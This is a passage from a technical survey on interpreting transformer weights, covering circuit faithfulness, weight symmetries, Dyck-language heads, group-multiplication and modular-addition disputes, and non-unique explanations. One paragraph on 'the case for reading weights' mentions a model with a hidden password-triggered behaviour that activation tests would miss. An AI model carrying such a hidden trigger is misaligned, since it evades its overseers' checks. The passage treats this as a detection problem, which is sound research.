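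- Some units change their function. One responds to male names in the full model and to female names in the circuit.
- Circuits can fail on slightly different inputs, as the next example shows.

The last test's task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" with "him". Every sentence used to find the circuit had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not match the second name's gender. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. On sentences with two names of the same gender, many of these circuits gave the correct pronoun a probability near zero, whereas the full model gave it 0.81 on average.

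The circuits can mislead because the search chooses which units to remove as well as which to keep. It can remove units whose effects happen to offset each other in a way that gives the right answer. In a reply to the post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition proposed a form of worst-case ablation that restores removed units in the most damaging combinations. A circuit that depends on a convenient choice of removals would fail this test.

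Two details limit this criticism. Drori set removed units to zero because this gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, but a pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 units. Drori also attributes the failures to the search, not to sparse training. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's test of single weights avoids this problem because it doesn't use such a search.

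### Ranking connections by measured effect

In practice, an analyst should rank connections by their measured effect on data, and report how that ranking differs from one by size.

1. Compute the virtual weights between the chosen concepts, then estimate the effect of each one on ordinary text. For connections to next-token scores, the effectiveness formula needs only one pass through the data, because the average in it does not contain the weight itself. For other connections in a large model, a cheaper measure is the size of the weight multiplied by the average activation of its source while its target is active. Turner and colleagues found that a measure of this type gives results close to effectiveness.
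2. Take the top connections from the ranking by effect, the top connections from the ranking by size, and a random sample of the others. Remove each one separately and measure the change in loss, with a confidence interval. Effectiveness has no sign, so only this step can tell helpful connections from harmful ones.
3. Remove groups of connections together, especially those that reach the same target by different paths, to find weights that cancel.
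4. Keep only the top connections in each ranking and compare the loss at several cut-offs.
5. Report how many of the top 100 connections by size are also among the top 100 by effect. List the large connections that had no measurable effect or a harmful one.
6. Describe the text, because the ranking may differ on other inputs. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights help to cause adversarial examples, inputs designed to make a model fail.

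For the token "IN", ranking the weights by size puts "utions" first, but ranking them by effectiveness puts "T" and "E" first, so a list of the largest weights would mislead an analyst. The two rankings nearly agree for the Chinese-text feature, so an analyst could read its largest weights directly.

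## Checking whether the weights determine the mechanism

A transformer's weights and architecture determine its output for every input. A decomposition contains only coefficients for a few matrices, along directions that an analyst has chosen. Even if every direction and coefficient is correct, they may fit several accounts of the mechanism, meaning the steps by which the model computes its output.

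### Rewriting the weights without changing the model

The freedom to replace $W_Q$ by $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ by $A^{-\top}W_K$, for any invertible $A$, can make one head look like two different ones. Take

$$W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rewritten matrices are

$$AW_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A^{-\top}W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

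Both versions have the same query-key matrix, with 2 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the head behaves identically, but the separate query and key matrices look quite different. Suppose the concept directions are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. In the original version, their query vectors are perpendicular, and each entry of the query depends on one concept. In the rewritten version, the query vectors are 45 degrees apart, and the first entry mixes the two concepts.

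Rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, changes the entries of the product too, from $M$ to $GMG^\top$. For a rotation $G$ by 45 degrees, the example becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Someone reading the entries would see two equally strong coordinates with a weak negative link between them, but the coefficients along the rotated concept directions are still 2 and 3.

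| Quantity | After the change by $A$ | After the rotation by $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| Entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ | Change | Change |
| Angles between query vectors, singular values of $W_Q$ | Change | Stay the same |
| Entries of the query-key matrix | Stay the same | Change |
| Singular values of the query-key matrix | Stay the same | Stay the same |
| Coefficients along concept directions that rotate with the residual stream | Stay the same | Stay the same |
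| Attention scores and model output | Stay the same | Stay the same |

Gradients also depend on how the weights are written. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) considers a head whose query matrix is multiplied by a factor $c$ and whose key matrix is divided by it. With $c = 10$, the gradient for the query matrix becomes ten times smaller and the gradient for the key matrix ten times larger. A ranking of heads by the size of these gradients can therefore change even though the model's output stays the same. This rescaling works even with rotary embeddings, which rule out most other choices of $A$.

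*On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) studies attention layers in which several query heads share keys and values. It proves that two sets of weights for such a layer compute the same function only if the heads' query-key and value-output products agree. The proof assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same query-key product. Under these assumptions, a layer's function and its products determine each other, which gives a reason beyond convenience to decompose the products.

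### Many attention patterns for one task

Models trained on the same task can also differ in ways that no change of coordinates removes. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied this with Dyck languages, which consist of balanced brackets of several types, so "[()]" is valid and "([)]" is not. To predict which closing bracket can come next, a model has to know the type of the last unclosed bracket. A head could get this information by attending to that bracket, and earlier researchers had reported such attention patterns.

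Wen and colleagues analysed two-layer transformers in which the first layer's output for a bracket depends only on its type and depth. Let $o$ and $c$ be these outputs for a matching opening and closing bracket, and let $x$ and $x'$ be the outputs for any two closing brackets in the query position. The balance condition is

$$(o - c)^\top W_K^\top W_Q\,(x - x') = 0.$$

In words, the gap between the scores of $o$ and $c$ is the same whichever closing bracket is the query. Wen and colleagues prove that, if every bracket contributes to the head's output, a model needs this property to predict optimally at every length.

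1. Insert many copies of a matched pair, such as "()", into a string. The correct prediction at the end stays the same.
2. If each pair added a nonzero vector to the head's output, enough pairs would drown out everything else once the model normalizes that output. The model would lose the type of the last open bracket.
3. The contributions of $o$ and $c$ must therefore cancel. If their scores are $s_o$ and $s_c$, this means $e^{s_o} W_V o + e^{s_c} W_V c = 0$, leaving out a step that subtracts the mean.
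4. Comparing the lengths of the two vectors gives $s_o - s_c = \log(\|W_V c\| / \|W_V o\|)$. The right-hand side does not contain the query.

The condition leaves much of the query-key matrix undetermined. Suppose there are two bracket types and four depths, and each combination of bracket and depth has its own dimension. The matrix then has 16 × 16 = 256 entries. There are eight matching pairs and eight possible closing brackets in the query position, so the condition amounts to 8 × 7 = 56 linear equations and leaves 200 dimensions of the matrix free.

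One solution sets every attention score to zero, so the head attends equally to everything. In the string "[()", the value vectors of the two round brackets cancel, leaving the square bracket's vector, from which the feed-forward network computes the answer. Models that Wen and colleagues trained with attention fixed in this way reached more than 99 percent accuracy. An analyst could not infer the task from such a model's attention pattern.

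Ordinary training also produced varied patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. All the models reached at least 97 percent accuracy, but most did not attend mainly to the last open bracket. Across 40 random starts, the squared difference between two models' attention patterns on one string of 16 brackets averaged 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it contained only type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends on how constrained the rest of the model is.

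Wen and colleagues call methods that examine single components in isolation "myopic", and they prove that such methods are also limited when applied to weight matrices. Their theorem concerns a large transformer with random weights and two smaller transformers that compute different functions. Setting some of the large model's weights to zero can make it approximate either smaller one. For any single matrix in the large model, there are, with high probability, two such versions that approximate different smaller transformers but have that matrix in common. Someone who saw only that matrix could not tell which function the model computes. The theorem shows that such pairs exist, but not that training often produces them.

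Wen and colleagues got a more useful measure by combining several matrices. They used the first layer's outputs together with $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ to compute how far each model violates the balance condition. Models with larger violations tended to do worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Penalizing these violations during training improved accuracy on long strings. The weights therefore contain information about how well a model learned the task, but no single matrix or attention pattern contains enough of it.

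### One set of weights, three accounts of group multiplication

Researchers can disagree about the mechanism even when they look at all the weights and find the same patterns in them. The clearest case concerns small networks that learn to combine permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Given two of the 120 permutations, $a$ and $b$, the network has to name the permutation $ab$ that results from doing $b$ and then $a$. With this operation, the permutations form the group $S_5$. The main networks in the dispute have one hidden layer and no attention.

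*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) explained the network with representation theory. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each permutation, so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the permutations. A representation is irreducible if it cannot be split into smaller ones. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network works in three steps.

1. It turns $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$.
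2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$.
3. For each candidate answer $c$, the output layer computes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(ab)\rho(c^{-1})$. This is largest when $c = ab$.

As part of their evidence, they decomposed the weights into concept directions, taken from the entries of the representation matrices, and a remainder. In the network they studied most closely, the decomposition did about as well on their tests as a weight decomposition could. Two representations accounted for almost 100 percent of the input weights and about 94 percent of the output weights. Removing the other 6 percent of the output weights lowered the loss by 12 percent, and keeping only that 6 percent reduced the network to guessing.

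Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same type of network in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They noticed that the inputs to each hidden neuron take only a few distinct values, and that permutations with the same value form a coset, the set formed by combining a fixed permutation with every member of a subgroup.

In one of their examples, a neuron helps detect whether $ab$ moves object 1 to place 5. Its input from $b$ depends only on the place to which $b$ moves object 1. Its input from $a$ depends only on the place from which $a$ moves an object to place 5. Each input is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. If the two places are the same, the inputs have opposite signs and cancel, and $ab$ moves object 1 to place 5. If the neuron is active, $ab$ therefore cannot move object 1 to place 5. Enough neurons of this kind identify $ab$ without multiplying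 any matrices.

Functions that are constant on certain cosets also lie mostly along the directions of particular representations, so the weight decomposition looked the same under both accounts. Chughtai and colleagues had also found that the outputs correlate with the traces in step 3, but counting shared cosets produces this correlation too.

Stander and colleagues then flipped the sign of one of the two inputs to the neurons, which reduced accuracy to zero. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent when they flipped both. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value also kept accuracy at 100 percent and lowered the loss. These results fit a network that only has to detect whether two inputs cancel, and Stander and colleagues argue that such results would not be expected if the network multiplied matrices.

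The interventions are weaker evidence for the coset account than they seemed, because they can also appear to support it when it is false. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, repeated them on a network where they knew the coset account could not hold, and the results went in the same direction.

Wu and colleagues found that, in the four-dimensional representation these networks use most, every permutation's matrix only reorders five evenly spaced vectors. Both earlier teams had missed this. A neuron's input from $a$ is the dot product of one of these vectors, after reordering by $a$, with a fixed vector. This explains why the input takes five values, is constant on cosets and involves one representation. In Wu and colleagues' description, the network has one neuron, or a group acting as one, for each of the 5 × 5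 = 25 pairs of vectors, and all of them share the same fixed vector. If a network follows this plan exactly and answers one input correctly, it answers all 14,400 correctly.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and tested each account by using it to prove a lower bound on the networks' accuracy. The coset account gave a bound of zero for every network. With the new account, they proved at least 95 percent accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to check every input. For many of the others, they found a specific deviation from the new account, such as missing pairs or a "fixed" vector that varies between neurons. Yet all 100 networks had both of the properties that the earlier teams had reported.

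The new account also explained why networks learn one four-dimensional representation much more often than another, as Chughtai and colleagues had found earlier. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the common representation and at least 100 for the rarer one.

The weights had correctly shown which representation each neuron depends on and the cosets on which its inputs are constant. They had not shown how the neurons work together, because both teams had described the neurons one at a time. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the proof built on the coset account may have given a needlessly low bound, so a bound of zero does not refute the account. A high bound is much stronger evidence, because it allows for every deviation from the account.

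### Clocks and pizzas

A similar dispute concerns networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder, as a clock does when 10 plus 3 hours gives 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers to do this with 59 numbers, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to be equal across all positions. Both learned to place the numbers around circles, with $a$ at $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ for some frequency $w$.

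There are at least two ways to add numbers placed like this. The "clock" algorithm adds the two angles, which requires multiplying parts of the two vectors. The "pizza" algorithm averages the vectors and looks at the midpoint, because the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer $c$:

$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)), \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\!\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)).$$

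The extra factor in the pizza formula comes from the length of the averaged vector. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. The midpoint of each pair is the centre, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. A network can compensate by using several circles with different frequencies.

The circles in the embedding weights fit both algorithms, so Zhong and colleagues ran further tests to tell them apart. They checked whether changing $a$'s vector affects the output in the same way as changing $b$'s, as it should under the pizza algorithm. The similarity was 99 percent in the network with equal attention and 33 percent in the one with ordinary attention. When they removed all but one circle from the network with equal attention, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and the clock formula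 about 75 percent. They concluded that this network uses the pizza algorithm and that the one with ordinary attention uses the clock algorithm.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute the second half of this conclusion in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They examined what reaches the hidden neurons after attention. In Zhong and colleagues' published clock and pizza networks, two dimensions explained more than 99 percent of the variation within a frequency, and the points formed the disc expected from adding vectors. Across 703 trained models, the neurons responded to very similar inputs with either kind of attention, though the small difference was statistically significant. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise in ordinary training.

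*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) proposes a more general description. Each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and the network combines several frequencies to leave only one. The paper treats clocks, pizzas and coset circuits as different implementations of this procedure. Researchers have not settled on one view, and *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the network with ordinary attention as a clock.

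Part of the disagreement is about how detailed the description of a mechanism should be. Two networks can both narrow down the answer frequency by frequency and still differ in how their scores depend on $a-b$. An analyst can avoid this disagreement by stating the formula and its predictions, because a label such as "clock" leaves unclear which of its implications the evidence supports.

### What a weight matrix leaves out

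A single matrix lacks at least three kinds of information about the mechanism. One is the inputs, so a large coefficient may link two concepts that never occur together.

A coefficient alone also doesn't determine how much attention a token gets, because the softmax depends on the scores of all the tokens. Suppose a coefficient gives one key token a scaled score of 3 and all the others score 0. The token gets 67 percent of the attention if there are ten others, but only 2 percent if there are 1,000. The same coefficient can therefore dominate a head's behaviour in a short prompt and have little effect in a long one.

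The effect of a matrix also depends on the other layers, so the same matrix, with the same coefficients, can implement different mechanisms. For example, a query-key matrix may give high scores when the query and key contain the same word. If each position contains only its own word, the head attends to earlier copies of the current word. If an earlier layer has copied the preceding word into each position, along the directions that the key side reads, the head can attend to the word that followed the earlier copy, which is the main step of induction.

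### Whether explanations are unique

The permutation and addition disputes raise the question of whether standard tests can ever single out one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) answered it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for networks small enough to list the candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

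They first looked for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own, then for the logic gates each neuron in those parts could represent. They found 85 such circuits with an average of 536 interpretations each, more than 45,000 in all. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could hold the algorithms' intermediate results. They found 159 placements that passed every intervention test, including some for each algorithm.

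As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise the researchers added, so there is little evidence for ruling out explanations. Language models process far more varied inputs, which might rule out more explanations, but their size also creates more candidates. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons in real models and found that several different groups can be sufficient for the same answer. These alternatives were common when the model's confidence was low and less common when it was high.

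Researchers have drawn different conclusions from this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes many misleading findings to the lack of a unique explanation. It recommends reporting every explanation that fits the evidence and choosing tests that can distinguish between them. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) accepts that explanations need not be unique and varies seven choices that analysts make when measuring a circuit. It concludes that the evidence for circuits does not hold under reasonable changes to these choices.

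*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that having multiple interpretations is sometimes harmless, because an interpretation depends on the chosen level of detail. For example, a complete list of a circuit's operations and a one-line summary can both be correct. Méloux and colleagues had tried to exclude such cases by fixing the level of detail, so this argument does not account for all of their examples.

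They also consider the practical view that an explanation may not have to be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. This is reasonable if they claim no more than that for the explanation. To change a model's output on familiar prompts, people can use any account that predicts the effect of the change. But accounts that agree on familiar inputs may differ on unfamiliar ones, so anyone who wants to predict the model's behaviour there has to choose between them.

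### The case for reading weights

Unfamiliar inputs are also the best reason to study weights. Activations exist only for inputs that someone has run, so, as *Weight Oracles* (2026) points out, methods based on activations cannot detect a hidden behaviour unless the analyst already knows which inputs to try. If a model behaves differently after a password, and no test prompt contains the password, its activations on those prompts will look normal even though the weights contain the connections that produce the behaviour.

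Weights can also support claims about every input. Wu and colleagues proved guarantees that cover all 14,400 pairs of permutations without running the network on each pair. They found the pattern behind these guarantees by examining the weights, after ablations and interventions had failed to reveal it. The earlier accounts in this dispute fell short because they used too little of the information in the weights, so the case for using weights is stronger than those failures might suggest.

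Some evidence suggests that strong connections in the weights also carry over to real prompts in language models. Golimblevskaia and colleagues examined one of the Gemma features that respond to "all". On their test prompt, the word itself contributed most to this feature, and the second-largest contributor was an early-layer feature that also stood out in the weights. This is a single example, from a model that also has strong but meaningless connections.

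In a large model, weights are most useful for suggesting what to test. An analyst can search them for unexpected connections, construct inputs that should activate those connections, and run the model to see what happens. Testing only the inputs that someone already thought of would miss these connections.

### From a reading to a claim about mechanism

Suppose an attention head in a language model has a large coefficient linking plural verbs to plural nouns. The head might find the verb's subject, or it might attend to the most recent plural noun. Both explanations fit the coefficient and predict the same attention in "the keys are".

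In a sentence such as "the keys near the cabinets are", a head that finds the subject should attend mostly to "keys", while a head that looks for the most recent plural noun should attend mostly to "cabinets". The analyst should write down these predictions before running the model on new sentences. Predictions of errors are especially informative because far fewer accounts can explain a particular mistake than a correct answer. For instance, the pizza algorithm predicts which pairs of numbers a network with only one circle will get wrong.

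An intervention can then test whether the head's attention has the supposed effect. The analyst could replace the plural component of the two nouns' key vectors with the corresponding component from singular nouns, and check whether the model's choice of verb changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists the assumptions behind such a test: the chosen components account for all the relevant paths, the swap doesn't activate paths that are normally dormant, and the measured output reflects the property in question. If another head can also find the subject, the verb may stay the same even though the interpretation of the first head is correct.

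Researchers should also run the same intervention on a control where the account is known to be false, as Wu and colleagues did when testing the coset account. For the plural head, the control could be another head that attends to recent nouns, whether singular or plural. If the intervention gives the same result there, it does not support the claim about subjects.

Another check is to repeat the whole analysis after rewriting the weights with a random invertible $A$. This doesn't change the model's behaviour, so if the conclusion changes, it came from the way the weights happened to be written. A claim about training in general also needs several random seeds, since Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different seeds learn different representations of the same group, even with identical data and architecture.
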